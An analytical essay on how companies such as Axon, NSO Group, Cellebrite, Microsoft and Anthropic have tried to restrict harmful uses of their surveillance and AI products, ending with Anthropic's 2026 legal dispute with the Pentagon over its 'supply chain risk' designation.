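Smith said that the police response in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour before killing the gunman, had left him "catastrophically disappointed". He argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a drone might save lives without one. He denied trying to profit from the tragedy and said there were easier ways to make money. He had described a similar drone in a 2019 book. Even Danielle Citron, one of the board members who resigned, believed he sincerely wanted fewer people to die from bullets.

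He also said that he had gone public to start a wider discussion, and that the drone was still only an idea. He told Reddit users that the board would have a say in the decision, and later complained that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. On this view, Axon had not yet broken its promise to consult the board before a launch. But it had also promised to let the board discuss risky technology while Axon was still considering it, and two days' notice of a new use for a weapon did not give the board a real chance to do that. Axon had no product close to sale, so it could have waited a month.

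Smith's defence of the board's limited power is more persuasive. He wanted members who were sceptical of the police because Axon makes tools for the police. If the board had "governing rights", he said, he would have needed more members with "pro-public safety" views, which would have defeated its purpose. The former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. If Smith had replaced three of the eight opponents with supporters, the board would have approved the trial by seven votes to five. A company that grants its board binding power therefore has more reason to appoint friendly members, unless someone else makes the appointments.

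### What happened to the board's advice

The board disbanded shortly after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which would advise on a limited number of products each year. An Axon executive vice president led it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. By 2023 Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website, and the new council's page had no public reports or operating principles. Axon (2026) still calls the council independent and says it guides product design.

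The pause on the Taser drone was partial at best. In January 2023, Smith demonstrated drone technology at a company conference and announced partnerships with several drone makers. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that The Markup described as a military drone maker. Sky-Hero already sold drones and ground vehicles, and had fitted some with a distraction device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones. Axon responded with an estimate that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

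In September 2023 Axon said that it was still exploring the idea of a drone armed with a Taser, had none for sale, and saw the most interest in its use by public safety agencies. Such use was closer to the police use the board had studied than to Smith's plan for schools. Axon's October 2026 announcement of a new body camera lists drones and robots among the company's hardware but does not mention any armed with a Taser.

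The decision on face recognition lasted longer. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force to put face recognition on body cameras, using Axon's equipment and software from another company, Corsight. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software looked for 6,341 people the police had flagged, The Record reported in *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. During the trial the cameras sent no alerts to officers on duty, and specialists reviewed the results later, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

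Axon's 2019 promise applied only "at this time", so the Edmonton trial did not break it. It is doubtful, though, that Edmonton met the old ethics board's conditions. The city's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection, which provided some democratic control, but the police announced the trial only the day before the cameras went into use. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and that the police answered that they did not need its approval. A former chair of Axon's ethics board told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)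 quotes Kate Robertson, a researcher at the lab, calling the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

In 2019 the board's members thought that short battery life would prevent continuous scanning. They expected that an officer would have to start each search, and that Axon could require a reason or a supervisor's approval at that point. The Edmonton cameras, however, ran automatically. The board had meant to reconsider face recognition once the software met its conditions, but by 2025 the board no longer existed.

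In 2019, the board also asked Axon to design its products to keep the records needed for audits. But Axon now sells Draft One, which uses AI to write police reports from body-camera audio. Investigators at EFF, a digital rights group, found no record of whether a false statement in a report came from the officer or the AI. EFF is not neutral, because one of the nine board members who resigned worked there, but its finding rests on public records and Axon's own manuals.

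### Votes, persuasion and resignation

The board won most of its changes without a contested vote or a resignation. Its members discussed data retention and audit trails with Axon's staff, and Axon changed its products. The members thought these discussions worked best before the company had spent much on a design. Persuasion was far less effective when Smith badly wanted the product.

The vote on the drone had little effect by itself, and Axon announced a version of the product less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons. But the vote made the resignations more damaging, because reporters could write that Axon had ignored most of its own advisers.

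The resignations had more effect, since Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, though heavy public criticism and the plan's obvious practical problems also contributed. The effect was modest, because Friedman himself thought Axon was a couple of years from having anything to sell, and Smith was promoting the idea again seven months later. By resigning, the members lost their early view of Axon's plans, and Axon replaced them with a council led by an executive.

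The risk that members would resign did not stop Smith. Either he did not expect them to leave or he was willing to lose them. A threat to resign works only on a company that still needs its advisers' approval, and members can carry it out only once.

Leaving was also easier for these members than it would be for many others. Nobody depended on $15,000 a year from Axon, and nine people left together. (When Alessandro Acquisti left Google's council by himself, Google could have replaced him.) The Axon members could also explain why they left, because Axon had already announced the drone. If Axon had kept developing the weapon in secret, the non-disclosure agreements would have allowed them to resign but not to tell anyone about it.

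## Vetting buyers one by one at NSO Group, Cellebrite and Microsoft

Axon's ethics board reviewed products but had no say over which police forces could buy them. NSO Group, Cellebrite and Microsoft have all vetted individual buyers, which is closer to what AI developers would do if they made sales depend on an ethics committee. NSO, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that lets a government secretly read the messages on someone's phone and listen through its microphone. Pegasus is not an AI system, but NSO is a useful case because a committee reviewed its sales and outsiders later documented what some of the approved buyers did.

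### NSO's committee and the sales it refused

In 2021 NSO's committee had five members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co finally gone transparent*. Three were senior NSO officials and two came from Novalpina Capital, the private equity firm that was NSO's main investor. The rules potentially allowed the Novalpina members, or NSO's general counsel Shmuel Sunray, to veto or slow certain deals. Sunray also consulted senior outside legal experts with backgrounds in civil society issues.

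This committee had more formal power than Axon's board, which could only advise. But every member worked for the seller or its main investor, so the review was internal. The outside experts advised Sunray but were not on the committee.

NSO staff first rated the risk of a possible sale. They then checked the customer and its country, and settled on what NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) calls a final risk classification. The committee could then approve the sale, refuse it or ask for more safeguards. NSO also needed an Israeli export licence, and it reassessed customers when their contracts came up for renewal. Its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said NSO was the first company in its industry to comply with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, Verdict reported.

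NSO says it rejected about 15% of potential new opportunities for Pegasus between May 2020 and April 2021 because of human rights concerns it could not resolve. TechCrunch's January 2026 article *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* reports that NSO said it rejected more than $20 million of new business on the same grounds in 2024. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* gives a total of over $300 million in rejected business across the company's history.

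All these figures come from NSO, which does not name the governments it refused. Israel might not have licensed exports to some of them anyway, in which case NSO lost no sales by refusing. A rejected "opportunity" may also have been a first enquiry that would never have led to a contract. NSO probably did give up some sales, but outsiders can't tell how many.

### Why approval did not prevent misuse

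In July and August 2020, while NSO was rejecting that 15%, government operators used Pegasus to hack the phones of 36 people at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported this in December 2020 and thought some of the operators probably worked for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, so the governments behind the hacking had passed its checks.

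In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying it without a licence. The department said foreign governments had used NSO's spyware to target journalists, activists, academics, officials and embassy workers. In October 2025 a US court ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users and to pay damages to Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

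Ron Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, told NSO that its pledges on social responsibility were "little more than theatre". He may be right about NSO's motives, but even a sincere committee would have struggled to predict what an intelligence agency would do in secret over several years. An agency that planned to spy on journalists would not say so, and one that wanted to catch terrorists might later decide that a journalist was helping them. The 15% figure also covers only new opportunities, and refusing those did nothing about customers who already had Pegasus.

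Suppose 100 governments apply to buy spyware, 20 of them would misuse it, and the seller rejects 15. NSO says it rejected 15 applicants, but the other numbers here are invented. If the seller's checks are good, 10 of the 15 are would-be abusers, which halves the number of abusers among its customers to 10. Now suppose that each year 3% of the 75 honest customers turn to misuse, perhaps after an election or a coup. After five years there are about 11 more abusers. No check before the sale could have found them, so the seller would have to catch them through monitoring or at renewal.

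NSO has investigated customers after selling to them. In 2024 it opened three investigations into possible misuse. It cut ties with one customer, required another to accept human rights training and monitoring, and asked that customer for more information about how it used the system. The request suggests that NSO had not been receiving this information routinely.

In its report for 2023, NSO said reports of misuse had fallen significantly in 2022 and 2023, and credited its compliance work. Victims rarely know they have spyware on their phones, so a fall in reports is weak evidence of a fall in misuse. NSO may also have lost some customers because of the blacklisting.

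Outsiders could judge such claims better if NSO published more. In 2019 Novalpina promised that NSO would aim to disclose everything important to civil society groups, except what had to stay secret for legal, safety or commercial reasons. Two years later Amnesty International (2021) wrote that this had "yet to materialize". When NSO published a transparency report, Amnesty International complained that it ignored compensation for victims. NSO has since become less open. Its report on 2025, published as it tried to enter the US market, leaves out how many customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses, according to the TechCrunch article. NSO also cited its engagement with the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to govern commercial spyware, but officials from both countries told The Record that they had not invited NSO.

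### Cellebrite and the Serbian authorities

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police forces tools that unlock phones in their possession and copy the contents. It says it set up an Ethics and Integrity Committee in 2021 to advise its board of directors on ethical business practices. Every year it also reviews where it does business, considering each country's political structure and commitment to democracy, human rights and privacy. Cellebrite says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020.

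In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that the Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tool to unlock the phones of activists and journalists without authorisation. Cellebrite investigated, and on February 25, 2025, it said it had "found it appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers" (quoted in Amnesty International, *Serbia*, 2025).

Three days later, Amnesty published another case. On December 25, when Amnesty's first report was already out, the authorities had detained a student activist after he tried to attend a ruling party rally, and Amnesty found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on his phone, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). Amnesty also found at least two further cases, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia*, and concluded that the Serbian security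 services still expected to face no consequences.

Amnesty discovered the misuse, and Cellebrite acted only after Amnesty had published its findings. Cellebrite said it had followed its ethics and integrity policies, but we can't tell from that whether its committee recommended or even discussed the suspension. The committee would have had trouble finding the misuse by itself, because to Cellebrite, unlocking an activist's phone looks much like unlocking a drug dealer's. Amnesty could tell the difference because it examined the phones and knew whose they were.

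Reviewing buyers by country is also rather blunt. It can rule out a dictatorship, but Serbia holds elections and its police have real crimes to investigate. Amnesty wanted all exports of surveillance and phone-forensics technology to Serbia to stop until it had independent oversight of such tools. That condition concerns the buyer's institutions more than its intentions, which makes it easier to check before a sale.

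### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft relies on its staff to notice doubtful sales. Employees must report any planned use of AI that might deny someone an important service such as housing or medical care, create a significant risk of harm, or restrict human rights. According to *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft's guide for other companies, a local colleague called a Responsible AI Champ then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for earlier decisions on similar cases. If those don't settle the matter, it goes to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of an internal committee called Aether. The senior leadership team decides novel cases with a high impact.

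Microsoft supported more than 450 such reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases. Other reviews covered Microsoft's own products, such as an AI agent that sends emails for its user. The company therefore reviews far more cases than an outside committee meeting a few times a year could, although many of them don't concern the buyer.

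The best-known refusal concerned a California law enforcement agency. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford University in 2019 that the agency wanted to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over". Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reports that Microsoft concluded police would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning too often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across a foreign capital. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* connects the California decision to the sensitive-uses review.

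Microsoft's guide appears to describe the same case, without naming the agency. The agency wanted to use face recognition for traffic stops, for checking prisoners in, and for confirming their identity as they moved around the prison. The working group judged each use separately. It called the use in traffic stops premature, and the agency dropped that plan after Microsoft explained why. It approved a trial in the prison on condition that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the software for anything else.

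As in the Calder example, the reviewers accepted some of the uses in an order, rejected one, and kept the customer. But Microsoft is the only source for how the review went, and it chose which case to publish.

A year later, in June 2020, Microsoft went much further. Brad Smith said it would not sell face recognition to any American police department until the country had a national law on the technology (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Amazon had announced a one-year ban the day before, and IBM had left the market earlier that week. All three acted during the protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd, so public pressure probably mattered more than anything the reviewers had learned about particular police forces. A ban by three large sellers also weakens the substitution argument, though smaller suppliers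 such as Corsight, which later worked with the Edmonton police, could still replace them.

### The audit of AnyVision

In June 2019 AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, announced a $74 million investment from a group that included Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12. The Israeli military had installed face scanners at crossings where Palestinians enter Israel from the West Bank, and the investment drew public criticism. According to PBS's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition startup*, Microsoft hired a team led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to check whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's principles.

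Holder's law firm, Covington & Burling, found that AnyVision's technology had not powered the mass surveillance programme in the West Bank that the press had alleged, so it could not substantiate a breach of the pledge that Microsoft required of companies it invested in. Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) explains that a minority investor does not get enough oversight or control over how a company uses sensitive technology.

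The audit tested only whether AnyVision had broken a pledge about mass surveillance. An ethics committee could also have asked whether Microsoft should profit from face scanners at military crossings at all. When Microsoft sold its stake, it stopped profiting from AnyVision but also gave up what little influence it had over whom the company later sold to.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

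Microsoft hired Covington again in August 2025, this time to investigate one of its own customers. On August 6 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the system had run since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit would store.

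Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, after employees complained. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but Unit 8200's recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud.

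The first review seems to have failed partly because some employees were not open with the reviewers. As IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, wrote in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), "those who knew most told the least". Davies and Abraham (2026) point out in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still its reservists. Their sources said some staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after the Hamas attacks of October 2023.

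On September 25, fifty days after The Guardian's article, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in the defence ministry. Brad Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft and Covington worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the ministry's files.

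The withdrawal had a limited effect on the military. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that it did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. The official would probably have said this even if it were false, but sources also told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military, which has hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, from moving the work to one of them.

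The inquiry had larger consequences inside Microsoft. On May 7, 2026, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Within days, the press reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving and that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli business. Several managers who worked on governance had reportedly left too.

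Microsoft closed the inquiry in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said Covington's factual findings had not changed, and did not mention the departures. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and to check periodically whether new events change how its policies apply to a customer. It also said it would review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and that it had opened a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. None of these measures gives anyone outside Microsoft a say in whether a sale goes ahead.

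### Information about the buyer

Before a sale, the seller's own staff usually know more about the buyer than any outsider does. They negotiate the contract, and their engineers may adapt the product to the buyer's needs. An outside committee would have to get most of its information from them. Relying on staff worked well in the California case because an employee reported the request and the agency had explained openly what it wanted.

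Vetting works much less well if the employees who know the buyer sympathise with it or have promised to keep its secrets. A security clearance can require a Microsoft engineer in Tel Aviv to keep secrets even from headquarters. The buyer then has some control over what the seller's reviewers can learn, and an external committee that relied on the same engineer would be no better informed.

Outsiders discovered most of the misuse after the sale. Amnesty examined victims' phones, Citizen Lab traced the spyware, and The Guardian found sources inside Unit 8200. An ethics committee would not automatically have had their information, since people leak to newspapers partly because newspapers publish. But an external committee could take complaints from people who think a customer has harmed them, and pay forensic specialists to investigate. Victims might trust it more than they would trust the company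 that sold the tool.

### Willingness to lose revenue

Internal reviewers turned business away at all three companies, so they do not always give in to the sales department. However, they seem to find it easier to refuse a new buyer than to drop an existing one. NSO reported rejecting 15% of new opportunities in a year, but it cut off one customer in 2024. Microsoft disabled particular services for one Israeli unit but kept the rest of its business with the defence ministry. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

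There may be good reasons for this difference. Cutting off a customer can breach a contract and disrupt harmless or valuable work along with the abuse. Microsoft, for example, said it would continue its work to protect Israel's cybersecurity. But the seller also has more to lose from dropping an established customer, and its staff have often spent years building the relationship, which are pressures that external committee members don't face.

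The three companies offer no direct test of this, because no external committee with binding power made any of these decisions. The closest example is Covington, an outside firm that Microsoft chose and paid. It cleared AnyVision in 2020 but found evidence against a valuable customer, Unit 8200, in 2025, so it was not simply telling Microsoft what it wanted to hear. But The Guardian had already published the story about Unit 8200 by the time Covington reported, so clearing the unit would have been awkward.

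### Acting after the sale

Each company had some way to stop a customer. Internal reviewers are better placed to do so, because an external committee would first need binding power over the company.

The harder problem is finding out about misuse in time. A company that hosts a system could often look at what a customer is doing with it, but Microsoft promises not to read customers' files in this kind of investigation. That promise protects hospitals and newspapers as well as spies, so dropping it would be a mistake. But it also means that hosting a system gives the seller less control in practice than in theory.

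Microsoft could have learned a lot without reading any of the stored data. According to leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers, enough for about 200 million hours of audio at 128 kilobits per second. It may not all have belonged to Unit 8200, but when an intelligence agency stores that much and also uses AI services that can transcribe and translate speech, someone should ask what it is storing. Covington's evidence included Microsoft's own records of storage and AI use, at least some of which must have existed in May 2025, when the first review found nothing wrong.

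A committee could ask for such records every quarter and question the customer whenever its usage rose sharply or changed in kind. Because the customer could lie, the committee would also need either the right to send in an inspector whom both sides trust or the power to suspend the service until the customer gave a better answer. An intelligence agency would probably reject an inspector, but it might accept limits on how much it can store and which AI services it can use, since Microsoft can check both from its billing records.

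## Anthropic's use restrictions and the Pentagon's refusal

Microsoft cut off a military customer's services only after a newspaper exposed what the customer was doing, whereas Anthropic tried to keep two limits on use in its terms with the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War). The department responded in early 2026 by trying to stop the rest of the government, and every company that supplies the military, from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic's executives chose the restrictions and negotiated over them without an external committee. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors but does not review sales. The case is therefore mainly evidence of how a powerful buyer may treat a seller that insists on restrictions.

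### From the contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

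That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

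On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the department to use and the second that the department needs it.

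Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal decision followed on March 3. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk. One was section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which Congress enacted in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems, and the other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the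 notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump and Hegseth ordered the government to drop Anthropic. Until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

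OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had refused, but argued that its stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were better safeguards than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI of sacrificing safeguards and lying about it. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

Anthropic and OpenAI name much the same dangers, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI's limits forbid anything the law allows. A contract term that repeats the law can still be useful, because it gives the seller grounds to terminate the contract if the buyer breaks it. But such a term would not have satisfied Amodei, who objected that the law on surveillance had gaps.

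Suppose an agency legally buys the phone location records of millions of Americans from commercial data brokers and asks an AI model to work out who attends which church, clinic or political meeting. Anthropic's restriction would forbid this as mass surveillance even if every step was lawful. OpenAI's restriction would forbid it only if its limit on surveillance goes further than the law.

Hegseth had insisted on full access for every lawful purpose, so he presumably thought OpenAI's terms allowed every lawful use. That is a fairly strong reason to doubt that they impose the same limits as Anthropic's, but it is not conclusive. Michael's email suggests the Pentagon was more flexible about wording than Hegseth's public statements implied, and the Pentagon may have given OpenAI a concession that it would not give Anthropic during their dispute.

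OpenAI may still be better able to enforce its limits, because it hosts the model and runs the filters, whereas Anthropic handed over a copy. A narrow limit that the seller can enforce may prevent more harm than a broad one that the customer could break without the seller ever finding out. But OpenAI would have to be willing to block the Pentagon just after the government punished a competitor.

### The case for the Pentagon

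The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts can hear complaints that an official has broken them. Citizens who think those laws are too weak can campaign to change them. But they can't vote out Anthropic's executives, and the restrictions those executives write into a contract constrain soldiers much as a law would, without public debate.

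The restrictions could also cause trouble during an operation. Officers would have to know whether a plan counted as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and if they were unsure, they would have to guess or ask the vendor. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. An officer defending a base against incoming missiles would not have time to make that call.

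An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that these questions also raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the California court that the company might go beyond raising concerns and manipulate the software.

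Another government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put the argument in its best-known form in May, when she told appeals judges that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that she also warned of restrictions embedded in the software without the government's knowledge and said Anthropic might add new red lines later.

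This is a serious argument, and it was strongest while Anthropic was the only supplier in the classified cloud, because the Pentagon had no ready alternative. It clearly justifies choosing another vendor. It may even justify telling military contractors to remove Claude from the products they sell to the Pentagon, since the department would otherwise still depend on it indirectly. But it does not justify making a housing regulator stop using Claude, or making a company that sells boots to the army stop buying it for its accountants.

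### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic denied wanting any part in military operations. Amodei said publicly that the department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. Before the government acted, he had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about. The two restrictions were fixed in advance, and uses they didn't cover needed no permission from the company.

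The telephone call is the weak point in this reply, because a company that can waive a rule by telephone is making a decision about the operation. Michael's description of this as an "approval role" is therefore understandable. However, Anthropic had offered the call as a way to relax a restriction, so the offer gave the Pentagon more freedom than a flat prohibition would have.

Anthropic had a much better answer to the fear of sabotage, because it could not access a model once it was installed. The Pentagon's staff and outside cloud providers also test each new version before the Pentagon approves it. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

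The government argued that Anthropic could build hidden restrictions into the next model. Judge Gregory Katsas took up this point at the May hearing, saying it hardly mattered which model the military was using at the time, because everyone knew it would need a different one three months later (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). He was right that Anthropic would regain some control at that point. But the Pentagon has the same problem with every developer whose models it cannot fully inspect, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

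### Two statutes and two courts

Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to hear challenges under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. The San Francisco case challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. The Washington case challenged the designation under the 2018 act.

Anthropic won the first round in California, where Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on March 26 that restored the situation that existed before February 27. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

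On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to move quickly. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but it called that harm "relatively contained" and was unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Under the two orders, Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but could not enter new defence contracts.

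At the hearing on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao were more concerned that the model was unpredictable. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a product can decline to buy it, which would be less intrusive than designating the seller a national security threat.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She did not believe the government's argument that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had then attacked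 the company's "arrogance" and ideology as well as its terms, while Michael kept negotiating.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. She found that the company did not fit section 3252's definition of an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system. Since April the government had been discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work, and Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

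In early September Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct about the designation under the 2018 act, which Lin's ruling did not affect, although his statement sounded like defiance of her.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers "any person", not only an adversary, and the dangers it lists include a risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges Katsas and Rao read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep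 using an old one for ever.

The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech. It thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI. The majority thought any failure to give early notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later presented its objections to Hegseth and failed to persuade him.

Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the act was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

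Her warning applies quite directly to OpenAI. Its filters can block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do, so on the majority's reading OpenAI has a greater ability to "deny" the military a function. The Pentagon agreed to those filters and currently has no dispute with OpenAI, but it could use the same statute if one arose.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the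 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In March, the company was on track to earn nearly $20 billion in annual revenue, so the contract made up about half a percent of that.

The retaliation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood in full, it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue connected with defence contractors and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to autonomous weapons.

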